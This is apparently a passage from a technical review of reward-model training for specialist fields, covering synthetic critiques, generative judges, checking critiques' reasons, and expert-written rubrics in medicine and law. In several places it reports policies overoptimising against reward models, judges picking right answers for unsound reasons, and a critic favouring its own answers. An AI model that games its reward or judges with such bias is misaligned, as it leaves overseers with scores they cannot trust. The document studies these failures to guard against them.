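In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) tested the first approach on 5,000 chatbot comparisons, each labeled by one paid crowd annotator. A language model critiqued each answer separately, without seeing the label or the other answer. The team added each critique to the end of its answer and trained the reward model on the combined text, using a pairwise loss with a larger margin between scores when the annotator's preference was clearer. The same language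 model also critiqued the answers used to test the reward model.

Critiques should help most when labels are scarce. A reward model given only the answer has to detect, for example, that the answer ignores a drug interaction. If the critique mentions the interaction, the reward model only has to learn that such a remark lowers the score.

Ye and colleagues tried six language models as critics and three starting points for the reward model. The table gives the plain average of accuracy over the four categories of RewardBench, for three of the critics:

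| Starting model | No critiques | Llama 2 7B critiques | Command R+ critiques | GPT-4 Turbo critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 49.7% | 47.0% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| Command 35B, base | 56.5% | 57.3% | 61.4% | 68.0% |
| Command R 35B, already preference-tuned | 69.5% | 61.2% | 61.1% | 70.4% |

The paper's best-known claim is that one preference pair with a good critique can be worth about 40 pairs without critiques. This comes from the 35-billion-parameter base model, which scored higher with 5,000 pairs and GPT-4 Turbo's critiques than with 200,000 pairs and no critiques. With Command R+ as the critic, 5,000 pairs matched about 90,000 pairs without critiques, a ratio of 18. Two weaker critics gave a ratio of about 12.

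These ratios are a poor guide to what 1,066 expert labels would be worth. With 5,000 plain pairs, the base model was right on only 25% of RewardBench's easy chat comparisons, far worse than guessing. Accuracy in that category rose to about 91% with more data, so the ratio's starting point is a reward model that barely worked.

The gain also varied with the model, the critic, the task and the number of labels. It was large for base models, strong critics and reasoning tasks. On reasoning tasks, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the 35-billion-parameter base model's accuracy from 72% to 85%. The gain shrank as the number of labels grew, and with Command R+ critiques it had almost disappeared at 200,000 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques added only one point to the preference-tuned model's average, and critiques from every other critic lowered it. On PandaLM, a separate test with labels from three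 human annotators, even GPT-4 Turbo's critiques lowered that model's accuracy from 63% to 51%.

A team that starts from a general-purpose reward model is closest to the preference-tuned case, which suggests a small gain from critiques or none. But critic models have improved a great deal since GPT-4 Turbo. The experiment can't show whether a stronger starting model or a stronger critic matters more, because it didn't include a much stronger version of both together.

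It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the critique's content. A critique often reveals the critic's overall rating of the answer, so the reward model may partly be copying an AI label, including any systematic errors in it. Ye and colleagues checked this by having Command R+ score the answers directly from 0 to 10. It ranked only 7% of the reasoning pairs correctly, but mostly because it gave both answers the same score and the test counted ties as errors. They didn't report the same check for GPT-4 Turbo.

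Using critiques this way also takes more compute, because the reward model needs a critique for every answer it scores, and a policy can write more than 100,000 answers during training. A policy could also learn to write answers that get overly favorable critiques. Ye and colleagues didn't train a policy, so they couldn't observe either problem.

### Training a reward model to write critiques

A generative reward model writes its own critiques, so it needs no separate critic. Expert labels contain no critiques to imitate, but developers can use the labels to select from the model's own attempts:

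1. The model writes several critiques of each labelled comparison, each ending in a verdict, without seeing the expert label.
2. The developers keep the critiques whose verdict matches the label.
3. They train the model on those critiques.
4. The improved model writes new critiques of the same comparisons, and the cycle repeats.

If the model writes eight critiques for each of 1,066 comparisons, it produces 8,528 critiques. If its verdict is right 75% of the time, about 6,400 pass the filter. Each specialist label then yields about six training examples on average, all with written reasoning. Because that reasoning comes from the model itself, the loop can help the model apply what it already knows about warfarin more reliably, but it can't teach the model pharmacology it never learned.

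Critiques that fail the filter are also useful as examples of what to avoid. Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) used them this way in *GFRIEND*, in a single round instead of a repeated loop. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on examples of step-by-step reasoning. The model then wrote several judgements of each labelled pair, with varied prompts and random settings so that the judgements differed. The team paired each judgement that agreed with the label with each one that didn't, and used these pairs for direct preference optimisation. For example, two correct judgements and three incorrect ones gave six training pairs.

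Those six pairs didn't count equally. Zhao and colleagues sorted the judgements by perplexity, which measures how surprising the model finds its own text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave each word (strictly, each token) a probability of about one half, on average. They converted it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = exp(−perplexity / τ)

If τ is 10, a perplexity of 2 gives 0.82 and a perplexity of 8 gives 0.45. Correct judgements above a threshold counted as "strong accept" (level 2) and those below it as "weak accept" (level 1). Incorrect ones became "strong reject" (−2) or "weak reject" (−1). The weight of a training pair was

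weight = log(1 + exp(α × difference in level))

With α set to 1, a strong accept paired with a strong reject gets a weight of 4.0, and a weak accept paired with a weak reject gets 2.1. Training therefore most strongly discourages judgements that are fluent but wrong.

Zhao and colleagues trained one model on 3,000 general pairs from a public Skywork collection. For medicine, they built 3,500 pairs from iCliniq, a medical consultation site, and used 3,000 for training and 500 for testing. They don't say who chose the preferred answers in either set, so the medical labels may not come from experts.

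| Judge | RewardBench | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | Medical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 65.0% | 62.9% | 66.4% | 51.0% |
| Conventional reward model, 3,000 pairs | 61.2% | 46.7% | 44.2% | 68.0% |
| GFRIEND, 3,000 pairs | 80.4% | 72.4% | 72.1% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 80.1% | 72.2% | 69.6% | 81.0% |

On this evidence, 3,000 labels brought a small model level with GPT-4o in medicine, since the two-point difference between them is within the margin of error for 500 test pairs. That would be an excellent return on a specialist budget, but there are several reasons for caution. The conventional reward model scored below chance on two of the general tests, so it was probably a poorly tuned baseline. When Zhao and colleagues removed either the sampled judgements or the weighting, accuracy fell from 84% to between 66% and 68%, no better than the conventional model.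 It would be odd for the two components to add 15 points together if neither adds much alone.

The medical pairs may also be easy to tell apart. If the preferred answers came from the site's doctors and the rejected ones from elsewhere, a model could learn to recognise the doctors' style. In law, Huang and colleagues' Qwen3-based generative reward model hardly improved after training on 6,000 AI-labelled pairs.

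Perplexity may be a poor measure of reasoning quality. In an example from the GFRIEND paper, the model's output picked neither of two titles for an academic article and stated that the choice depended on the article's focus. This evasive text scored 0.72, well above the threshold of 0.5.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

The filter checks only the verdict, and there are only two possible verdicts. A critic that guesses therefore passes half the time. Suppose the model understands half of the comparisons and guesses on the rest. Out of every 100 critiques, 50 pass because the model understood the question and 25 pass by luck, so a third of the critiques that it then trains on have no sound basis. More generally, if the model's verdict is right a fraction a of the time and all its errors come from guessing,

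share of kept critiques that passed by luck = (1 − a) / a

The share kept by luck is 11% for a model that is right 90% of the time and 67% for one that is right 60% of the time. The filter works far better on maths problems with a hundred plausible answers each. If a model solved half of these problems and guessed on the rest, only about 1% of its kept solutions would be right by luck.

Drawing more critiques per comparison doesn't change this share. It only makes each comparison, including those the model doesn't understand, more likely to have at least one critique that passes. With eight guesses, the chance is 99.6%. The same applies to comparisons the specialist got wrong, where the critique that passes argues for the worse answer.

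Critiques that give bad reasons pass more often than guesses if those reasons correlate with the labels. For example, if the specialists chose the longer answer 60% of the time, critiques that always favor the longer answer pass 60% of the time. Each round of training then makes such critiques more common.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge prefers the right answer for the wrong reason. In the paper's example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer to the clinical one, but cites the sympathetic answer's bulleted list as the reason. To detect such cases at scale, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each comparison and then check whether the judge's critique identified the same decisive points. For HelpSteer3, a public dataset with human verdicts and written reasons, Gemini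 condensed the annotators' reasons into the reference.

Before training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave unsound reasons for 40.0% of its correct verdicts. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only verdicts matching the label raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised that share to 46.9%. Reinforcement learning is a continuous version of the bootstrapping loop. It makes critiques that match the label more likely and the others less likely, while the loop discards those that don't match.

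The change was less consistent for an 8-billion-parameter model. Its share of unsound reasons fell by about one percentage point on HelpSteer3 and rose by one to two points on two other benchmarks. The measure also favours critiques that resemble Gemini's, and Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest share of unsound reasons of any model tested, at 5.6%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided part of that problem in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* by comparing critiques with reasons that people had written. They also used HelpSteer3, whose annotators they describe as experts. GPT-5 split each annotator's explanation into separate points, and another model measured what share of them appeared in the judge's critique. Training the judge only on verdicts lowered this share from 25% to 21%. On creative-writing comparisons judged by a different group of people, it fell from 24% to 17%.

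One of their examples is about short advertisements, limited to 100 characters, for a game called Tips. The annotator preferred answer B because answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, although B also had a fault. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 found three of the annotator's four points, while o3-mini found none and instead praised B's emoji and its heading, which stated that the advertisements were under 100 characters.

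Wang and colleagues also found that during verdict-only training, the share of listed reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The model stopped checking character counts because doing so takes effort and seldom changes the reward.

A judge that reaches correct verdicts for bad reasons becomes a problem when a policy trains against it and finds answers that satisfy those reasons. Lai and colleagues compared two judges with almost the same accuracy on human labels, 74.1% for Qwen3-14B and 74.7% for a specialised judge called RRM-32B. RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts. Policies trained against either judge earned steadily rising rewards, but on outside benchmarks the one trained against RRM-32B collapsed while the other kept improving. Across a handful of judges, accuracy on the HelpSteer3 labels correlated only weakly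 with the quality of the resulting policy (0.37), while the share of comparisons on which a judge got both the verdict and the reason right correlated strongly (0.95). With so few judges, neither figure is precise.

### Rewarding sound reasons

The most direct remedy is to give a reward only when the verdict and the reason are both right. Lai and colleagues did this during training with an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, which compared each critique with the reference explanation. For the 14-billion judge, the share of unsound reasons fell to 29.2%, and accuracy rose slightly, to 76.3%. The team then trained a policy against each judge. The policy started with an average of 53.9 over eight benchmarks and ended with these scores:

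| How the judge was trained | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Rewarded for the verdict and the reason | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Training the judges on verdicts alone made almost no difference to the policies, even with tens of thousands of labelled pairs. Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit from checking reasons. They multiplied the verdict reward by a score for how many of the annotator's points the critique contained and how early it listed them. This raised the share of human points in the critiques to 37%, and the average accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter judge on two difficult benchmarks rose from 76.8% to 82.9%. When they rewarded the reasons alone, the model began giving verdicts that contradicted its critiques.

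Both methods need a reference explanation for every comparison. If specialists write the explanations, each label costs more. Lai and colleagues had Gemini write most of theirs after telling it which answer had won. This is risky in a specialist field, because a model that can't identify the pharmacist's reason for choosing A can still produce a plausible justification for A.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, needed human explanations for only a fifth of their data. They had 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with critiques by human annotators, and the rest came from public datasets and had only labels. A second model learned from the human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given comparison should cover. A third checked the judge's critiques against that list. If m is the number of points covered correctly, u the number left out and e the number misstated,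 the critique's score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three points, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had omitted both of the last two, it would score 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. The score counts toward the reward only when the verdict is right. Adding this reward raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 65.9% to 69.2% for a 4-billion-parameter judge and from 67.4% to 70.3% for a 12-billion-parameter judge, relative to training on the same comparisons with a reward for the verdict alone.

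In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) rated critiques without reference explanations. They sampled eight critiques for each of about 12,000 human-labeled HelpSteer3 comparisons, then used language models to rate whether each critique's claims about the two answers are true, whether it addresses the differences that matter, and whether its verdict follows from what it has established. For the last check, any criterion the critique doesn't address could favor either answer. For code and science questions, correctness carries 40% of the weight and the other criteria share the rest. A critique that shows only that A is more correct doesn't justify choosing A, because B might win on everything else. If it also shows that A follows the instructions better, which carries another 25%, A has 65% of the weight and wins regardless of the remaining criteria.

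Compared with verdict-only training on the same data, accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences between answers, rose from 73.5% to 76.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge and from 63.3% to 67.0% for a Llama judge. Sun and colleagues also edited one answer in each of 1,000 comparisons to change an important fact about it. The untrained Llama judge updated its critique 64.5% of the time, and the trained one 88.9%. A medical team could easily run the same test by removing the warning about bleeding from answer A and checking whether the critique still describes A as including it. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, though, a sound critique doesn't prove that the model reached its verdict for the reasons it wrote down. Their ratings also depend on language models, which may miss the same dangerous interaction as the judge.

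These methods also use labels that verdict-only training wastes. In verdict-only training, if all eight critiques of a comparison reach the right verdict, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish the better ones. The same is true if all eight are wrong. Suppose the model is always right on 60% of the specialists' comparisons and always wrong on 10%. Verdict-only training would then use only 320 of the 1,066 labels and waste the other 746, worth about $28,000.

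Sun and colleagues make use of comparisons on which all the critiques are correct by training the model to prefer the best-supported critique to the worst-supported. Adding these pairs to verdict-only training raised the share of RM-Bench comparisons that the judge got right in both answer orders from 46.7% to 52.9%. But they discard every comparison on which all the critiques are wrong, and those are the cases where an expert label corrects the model most. Li and colleagues recover some of these by showing the model which points a failed critique missed or got wrong, without revealing the label, and asking for a revision. If the revised critique reaches the right verdict, it replaces the failed one. Leaving out this step lowered the 12-billion-parameter judge's average by about one point.

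Another check is whether a critique helps someone improve the answer. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) describes a filter in which several language models revise an answer using each of two critiques. The pair stays in the training data only if the supposedly better critique leads to better revisions, so a vague or mistaken critique is less likely to pass. In maths, the system can compare the revised answer with the known solution. In other subjects, a reward model scores the revisions, so a medical team would need a good medical reward model before it could use the filter to train one.

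All of these experiments except GFRIEND used about 12,000 comparisons or more, at least eleven times the number in the specialist budget. They show that checking critiques' reasons works better than checking their verdicts when labels are fairly plentiful. With a thousand labels, critiques that reach the right verdict for unsound reasons should be at least as harmful, but the size of the benefit from checking reasons is still a guess. A team can have specialists read 100 critiques that passed the filter to estimate the share with unsound reasons to within about ten percentage points. At five minutes per critique, this costs $1,250.

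### Showing critiques to the experts

The remaining use of critiques is to try to improve the labels, without changing the reward model. Before choosing between the two ibuprofen answers, the pharmacist reads an AI-written critique of each. A critique might point out a mistake that a tired reader would miss, or save time looking up a dose, but it might also persuade the pharmacist of something false.

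Ye and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which AI critiques helped human annotators find flaws they might otherwise have missed. Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily mean choosing the better answer more often, since a critic can list flaws in both. Skywork's annotators gave more useful labels when they had AI assistants along with other aids, but the team didn't measure the assistants' contribution separately. Neither result shows how much time critiques save a specialist or how many errors they cause.

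A rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose specialists working alone are right 82% of the time, the critique favours the right answer 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. On 13.5% of comparisons, the critique is right and the specialist would have been wrong. On 20.5%, the critique is wrong and the specialist would have been right. The critique therefore has more opportunities to do harm than good, and it helps only if specialists can tell a good critique from a bad one:

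| Errors that critiques correct | Right verdicts that critiques overturn | Specialists' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no critiques | no critiques | 82.0% |
| 50% | 10% | 86.7% |
| 50% | 40% | 80.6% |

The percentages in the first two columns are shares of the comparisons where the critique and the specialist would have disagreed. A critic that was right 90% of the time would instead have more chances to help (16.2% of comparisons) than to hurt (8.2%).

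Saving time could make up for some loss of accuracy. If critiques cut the time per judgement from 15 minutes to 10, the $50,000 budget would buy 2,000 labels instead of 1,333. By the (2p − 1)² rule, the larger set would be worth more as long as accuracy stayed above about 76%. But that rule assumes random errors, and errors caused by critiques all follow the critic's preferences. If the critic favoured its own answers, as GPT-5 did when it judged clinical advice, its critiques would bias a whole panel of surgeons in the same direction. The reward model would then learn that bias from labels that look like independent expert opinion.

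Shared critiques also make the usual checks less useful. Two specialists who read the same critique will agree more often even if neither has become more accurate, so a higher kappa may reflect the critique's influence. A team that wants to know where an AI judge goes wrong also needs expert labels that no AI has influenced. The specialists who label the 267 test comparisons should therefore see only the prompt and the two answers.

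For the training labels, a team can test whether critiques help by having specialists record a verdict, read the critique, and then decide whether to change the verdict. The critiques affect accuracy only through the verdicts that change. At the rates in the table's second row, 200 comparisons would produce about 18 changes. Three other specialists could judge each of those without critiques for about $2,000 in total, and if they mostly agreed with the original verdicts, the critiques would be making the labels worse. Measuring the time saved requires a separate group who see the critiques from the start, because specialists who must first reach a verdict alone save no time.

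## Collecting written feedback and rubrics from experts

When a pharmacist picks the better of two answers, that preference applies only to those two. If the pharmacist also writes down the reason, such as that answer B approves ibuprofen for a patient on a blood thinner, the reason also applies to any later answer that recommends a dangerous combination of drugs. An AI-written critique may miss the reason, but the pharmacist already knows it and needs perhaps another minute to write it down.

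A preference label carries at most one bit of information, and less if experts make mistakes. Labels from a specialist who is right 82% of the time carry about 0.32 bits each, so 1,066 of them carry about 340 bits. Suppose that one of the 4,096 features in a reward model's scoring layer detects answers that recommend an interacting drug. Identifying that feature takes 12 bits, because 2¹² = 4,096. That requires at least 12 labels from a perfect expert, or 38 from one who is right 82% of the time, and in practice far more, because few comparisons split the remaining candidate features evenly. An expert who names the fault in a written comment provides all 12 bits at once.

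Written feedback from experts works only if a language model can read it and find the same faults in new answers. Researchers therefore give the feedback to generative reward models, either as comments on individual answers or condensed into a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring answers.

### Training, stopping and asking again

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) measured how much written feedback a policy needs. Strong Claude models stood in for the expert, so no person judged any answers. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued each story and scored it from 0 to 100. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, which Claude Opus 4.5 critiqued and scored in the same way. In each task, the reward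 model was the same kind of model as the policy, so it was a weaker judge than the expert.

To find out how much improvement was possible, they first trained each policy directly on the expert model's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 graded answers and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The performance gap recovered is the share of that improvement that a cheaper method achieves:

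performance gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

For the stories, recovering 35% of the gap means gaining about 14 points.

The cheaper methods all repeat the same loop:

1. The expert grades a sample of the policy's current answers in writing.
2. The developers use these gradings to update the reward model.
3. The policy trains against the updated reward model.
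4. Training stops when the policy starts to overoptimise, and the loop begins again with the policy's latest answers.

Ye and Benton tried two ways to do step 2. The simpler one changes only the reward model's prompt. Opus read ten graded answers and the weaker grader's assessments of them, then wrote a rubric to bring the weaker grader closer to the expert. It wrote 20 rubrics for the stories and 10 for the plans. The reward model combined the three rubrics whose scores best matched the expert's on 800 to 960 other answers. After every 50 training steps, the expert graded about 100 new answers, and training stopped if their average score had clearly fallen. Stopping promptly is important because overoptimisation was hard to reverse.

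They chose among the rubrics by correlation. For each prompt, they compared how far the reward model and the expert placed each answer above or below the average for that prompt, a quantity called the advantage. The reasoning is that a small training step changes an answer's probability roughly in proportion to its advantage under the reward model. The expected change in the expert's score is then

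change ≈ step size × average of (expert score × reward model's advantage)

Because the advantages for a prompt average zero, this is the step size times the covariance between the two judges' scores, so a positive correlation should mean that training helps. In practice the estimate was too optimistic, often predicting gains while the expert's score fell. Ye and Benton suggest that answers can collapse suddenly, for example by becoming incoherent or far too long, which a formula for small steps doesn't capture. The correlation was still useful for choosing between similar rubrics, although measuring it cleanly took about a thousand gradings.

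The other way to update the reward model is to fine-tune it on the expert's written gradings, so it learns to write a similar critique before giving a score. With this method, the updates came at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 training steps.

| How the reward model used expert feedback | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, plans |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's grading instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric in the prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer gradings | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
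| Fine-tuning, smaller sets | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, largest sets | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The percentages are the share of the performance gap recovered, and the savings are relative to training directly on expert scores. In the first row, the developers used the expert only to decide when to stop.

Rubrics were cheap, but nearly all of the improvement in the stories came from the first rounds, and later rewrites of the rubric added little. For Haiku, the rubrics did no better than the untuned grader, which already recovered 39% of the gap. Showing the reward model a few of the expert's gradings as examples also mostly failed. The exception was giving each story topic its own examples, which recovered about 35% of the gap with around 5,000 gradings but did not help for Haiku.

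The story rubrics took about 3,000 gradings, mostly to choose between rubrics and to watch for overoptimisation. Those gradings need only a score, so a human expert could provide them faster than they could write full critiques.

Fine-tuning recovered much more but needed a large first batch. The smallest setting for the stories used 3,000 gradings at the start and 1,500 at each update, with nine passes over the data. The largest used 20,000 at the start and 10,000 at each update. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on fewer gradings, its scores agreed less with the expert's than they had before training.

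### Which part of the feedback helped

Ye and Benton tested whether the written text was necessary by training a reward model to predict only the expert's score, using as many gradings as the largest fine-tuning run. Each update restored this model's agreement with the expert on the policy's latest answers, but the policy overoptimised against it within 200 steps, and the agreement collapsed again. With the reward model trained on full written gradings, the policy could train for 800 steps between updates without overoptimising.

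The result is strong evidence for training on experts' written feedback, but the model trained on it also generated reasoning before its score, while the score-only model produced a score immediately. Training a generative reward model on its own critiques, keeping only those that reach the expert's score, could help separate the effect of the experts' feedback from the effect of reasoning before scoring.

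In another comparison, the developers removed the expert's scores and kept the comments. The reward model was given the comments on an answer and wrote its own grading. The developers discarded any grading that mentioned the comments, then trained the reward model on the rest. This worked equally well with or without the expert's score, and it recovered about 80% of the gap in the story task. Human experts might therefore be able to skip the score, which is hard to give consistently. Opus 4.1's scores for the same story varied with a standard deviation of four to five points.

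Feedback on the policy's latest answers also mattered. Ye and Benton retrained the story policy from its starting point with reward models from different rounds. The second- and third-round models recovered the full gap, but the first-round model, which had learned only from the starting policy's answers, did not. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on those answers, and the difference appeared only after several hundred steps of training.

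Two rules for choosing which answers the expert should grade gave no clear improvement in the rubrics over random choice. One rule favoured answers on which the reward model's repeated scores varied most, and the other favoured answers on which it disagreed most with the expert. The difference between rules was smaller than the difference between two rubrics written from the same gradings. But this test covered only prompted reward models, each using five to ten graded answers from a pool of about 100, and it measured agreement with the expert without training a policy. It is therefore weak evidence about active selection for a thousand comparisons.

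The study covers two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. Opus, the expert model, both gave the feedback and scored the results, so a recovered gap means that Opus rated the stories higher, and human readers might not agree. Opus was also probably more consistent than a panel of people would be, and its judgements may be unusually easy for Haiku to imitate because both models come from the same developer.

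Collecting this many gradings from human experts would also be expensive. If reading a 1,000-word plan and writing a critique takes half an hour at $150 an hour, each grading costs $75. The 3,000 gradings used for the story rubrics would cost $225,000. The smallest fine-tuning run used about 7,500, judging by the reported saving, and would cost about $560,000. The $50,000 budget buys 667 gradings, which is below the range where fine-tuning worked in these experiments.

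### Rubrics revised by physicians

The expert can also write criteria before the policy produces an answer, and one set can then be used to score thousands of answers. Lyu and colleagues collected rubrics from the physicians who had relabelled their 7,034 medical comparisons. Those physicians had agreed only moderately. After they voted, GPT-5.1 read each question, both answers and the majority choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria. For the warfarin question, a criterion might be "warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin".

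One physician then marked criteria that were wrong or ambiguous and noted anything missing. GPT-5.1 rewrote the rubric, and a second physician checked the changes. The rubric went through another round unless both physicians accepted it. They accepted 75.3% of the rubrics after one round, 15.4% after two and the rest after three.

The physicians worked 632 hours at $24 an hour, which cost $15,173, or $2.16 per question. They spent an average of only 5.4 minutes on each question, apparently including the original verdicts, so most of the revisions must have been light. At $150 an hour, the same work would cost about $95,000.

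Lyu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on these questions by reinforcement learning. The policy wrote eight answers to each question, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked them against the rubric. The table shows scores on HealthBench and on two parts of LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
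|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| AI drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Physician-revised | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| General principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| General principles, 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

The physician-revised rubrics raised the score on the hard questions by 17.7 points, and the unrevised AI drafts alone raised it by 16.0. The revisions helped more on HealthBench as a whole and on medical reasoning, but the safety and ethics score was lower with them. Without repeat runs, it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are real.

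The drafts still depended on physicians, because GPT-5.1 was given the answer most of them had preferred. Training a policy on drafts based on the lay users' choices instead would show how much the physicians' preferences contributed, but Lyu and colleagues didn't do this.

For the last two rows of the table, Lyu and colleagues turned the revised rubrics into principles that apply across many questions. They sorted the rubrics by the urgency of the case, the kind of uncertainty involved, the user's expertise and the task. A language model grouped and condensed similar criteria, and physicians edited the result into 119 principles. Under one principle, answers about cases that might be serious should use calm language and give ordered next steps, including when and where to seek emergency care. For each new question, GPT-5.1 retrieved the relevant principles, about 23 on average, and turned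 them into specific criteria. The physicians' work on 7,034 questions thus produced rubrics for another 16,872, and no physician wrote or checked those rubrics.

Lyu and colleagues trained on between 1,000 and 20,000 different questions, making more passes over the smaller sets to keep the amount of computing the same. Scores on the hard HealthBench questions rose with the number of training questions, most steeply between 1,000 and 5,000. A team that can afford only a thousand physician-revised rubrics would therefore have good reason to turn them into principles and apply those principles to more questions.

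Rubrics did not help the policy generalize when it only imitated answers written to satisfy them. In a pilot, GPT-5.1 was shown the physicians' criteria for 3,000 HealthBench questions and wrote 9,000 answers, which were then used to train Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B's score on those questions rose from 41% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 held-out questions did not lastingly improve.

### Separate criteria and a safety veto

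Overall votes like those on the MOOVE platform don't record which qualities decided the choice. To avoid this problem, judges in *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compare the answers on one criterion at a time.

They sort the criteria into three groups. Proficiency criteria cover accuracy and completeness, and each has a weight, typically between 0.02 and 0.05. Excellence criteria give bonus points for qualities such as empathy. Safety criteria describe serious errors, such as invented facts or dangerous advice. In a comparison, the answer with fewer safety violations wins. Proficiency breaks ties on safety, and excellence breaks any ties that remain.

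Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so Geng and colleagues combine the groups as

reward = (proficiency + α × bonuses, limited to between 0 and 1 + β) − λ × safety violations

The proficiency weights add up to 1, and β leaves room for bonuses on a fully proficient answer. Safe answers score at least zero, and because the penalty λ is at least 1 + β, any violation brings the score to zero or below.

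Suppose α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and λ = 1.2. Answer A, which advises against ibuprofen, scores 0.6 for proficiency and earns no bonuses, so its reward is 0.6. Answer B is longer and friendlier. It scores 0.7 and earns two bonuses, for a total of 0.9, but it approves a dangerous combination, and the penalty of 1.2 lowers its reward to −0.3. If the penalty were only 0.2, B's reward would be 0.7, which is higher than A's.

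Geng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the criteria for about 50,000 medical prompts. In each round, medical professionals corrected a batch of 500, and the corrected criteria became examples in Gemini's prompt for the next round. By the end, 96.4% of the criteria passed expert review. GPT-4.1 then judged the answers on each criterion, and its judgements matched those of human experts 93.2% of the time. Geng and colleagues don't report how many hours the corrections took in total.

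The reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, takes a prompt, an answer and one criterion as input. A pair of answers with seven applicable criteria therefore becomes seven training comparisons, each with its own label. The labels aren't independent, but together they show which differences between the answers matter and which answer each difference favors.

Ten physicians with at least five years' experience labelled the 795 test cases. They spent about 30 minutes on each case and were paid $4 for it. At $150 an hour, having one physician judge all 795 would cost about $60,000. Their weighted kappa was 0.88, far above the 0.47 for overall preferences in ClinAlign. Precise questions with detailed definitions probably explain part of the difference. But they don't guarantee agreement, since the HealthBench physicians disagreed even over single criteria.

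On these cases, the reward model picked the better answer 86.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for GPT-5 and 64.3% for the untrained Qwen3-8B. It also led GPT-5 by ten points on safety criteria, although only 230 comparisons tested those. The test favored the reward model because the same procedure produced the criteria for both training and testing.

The evidence about policies is less reliable. In their abstract, Geng and colleagues credit the trained policy with gains of 22.3% in accuracy and 21.7% in safety, but those numbers match the differences between the reward model and the untrained Qwen3-8B when both act as judges. Another table lists a safety score of 90.26% for the policy, but the main results give the same figure as the reward model's accuracy on proficiency. A chart shows the trained policy ahead of its rivals on HealthBench, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

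### Turning rubric scores into a legal reward model

A rubric can also be used to label comparisons for a conventional reward model. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) did this for Chinese law. Legal experts listed the requirements of a good legal answer, compared language models' answers with reference answers to find common errors, and combined the requirements and errors into a set of criteria. Fixed rules and an AI judge then did all the scoring. The paper doesn't report how many experts took part or how many hours they worked.

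The criteria cover style, content and reasoning:

- For style, rules measure how far an answer departs from 1,000 real court judgments in its legal terms, emotive words, conjunctions, sentence lengths and common phrases.
- For content, the AI judge gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer handles each of the parties, the facts, the statutes and the decision.
- For reasoning, rules or the AI judge check whether the steps are in order, complete, correct and free of repetition.

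Cai and colleagues had five language models answer each question and scored the answers with the rubric. They paired answers to the same question that had different scores, treated the higher-scoring one as the winner, and dropped questions on which all five answers tied. For content, 2,736 questions gave 2,244 pairs. They trained a separate reward model for each of the three areas with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. One reason for training reward models is that two answers often get the same rubric score even when one is better, while a reward model nearly always ranks one above the other.

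The table shows how well each method chose between answers. The style test is to tell a real judgment from an AI-written one, and the other two are to pick the best of five answers:

| Method of choosing | Style, accuracy | Content, average score | Reasoning, overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50.0% | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Rubric | 79.0% | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| Reward model trained on rubric scores | 81.8% | 66.3 | 50.5 |
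| Skywork's general reward model, Qwen3-based | 78.5% | 68.0 | 50.2 |

The trained reward models did better than the rubrics that had labelled their training data. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the finer distinctions that a continuous score allows. General knowledge in the underlying Qwen3-8B may also have helped, since a reward model can learn signs of quality that correlate with a high rubric score but aren't in the rubric.

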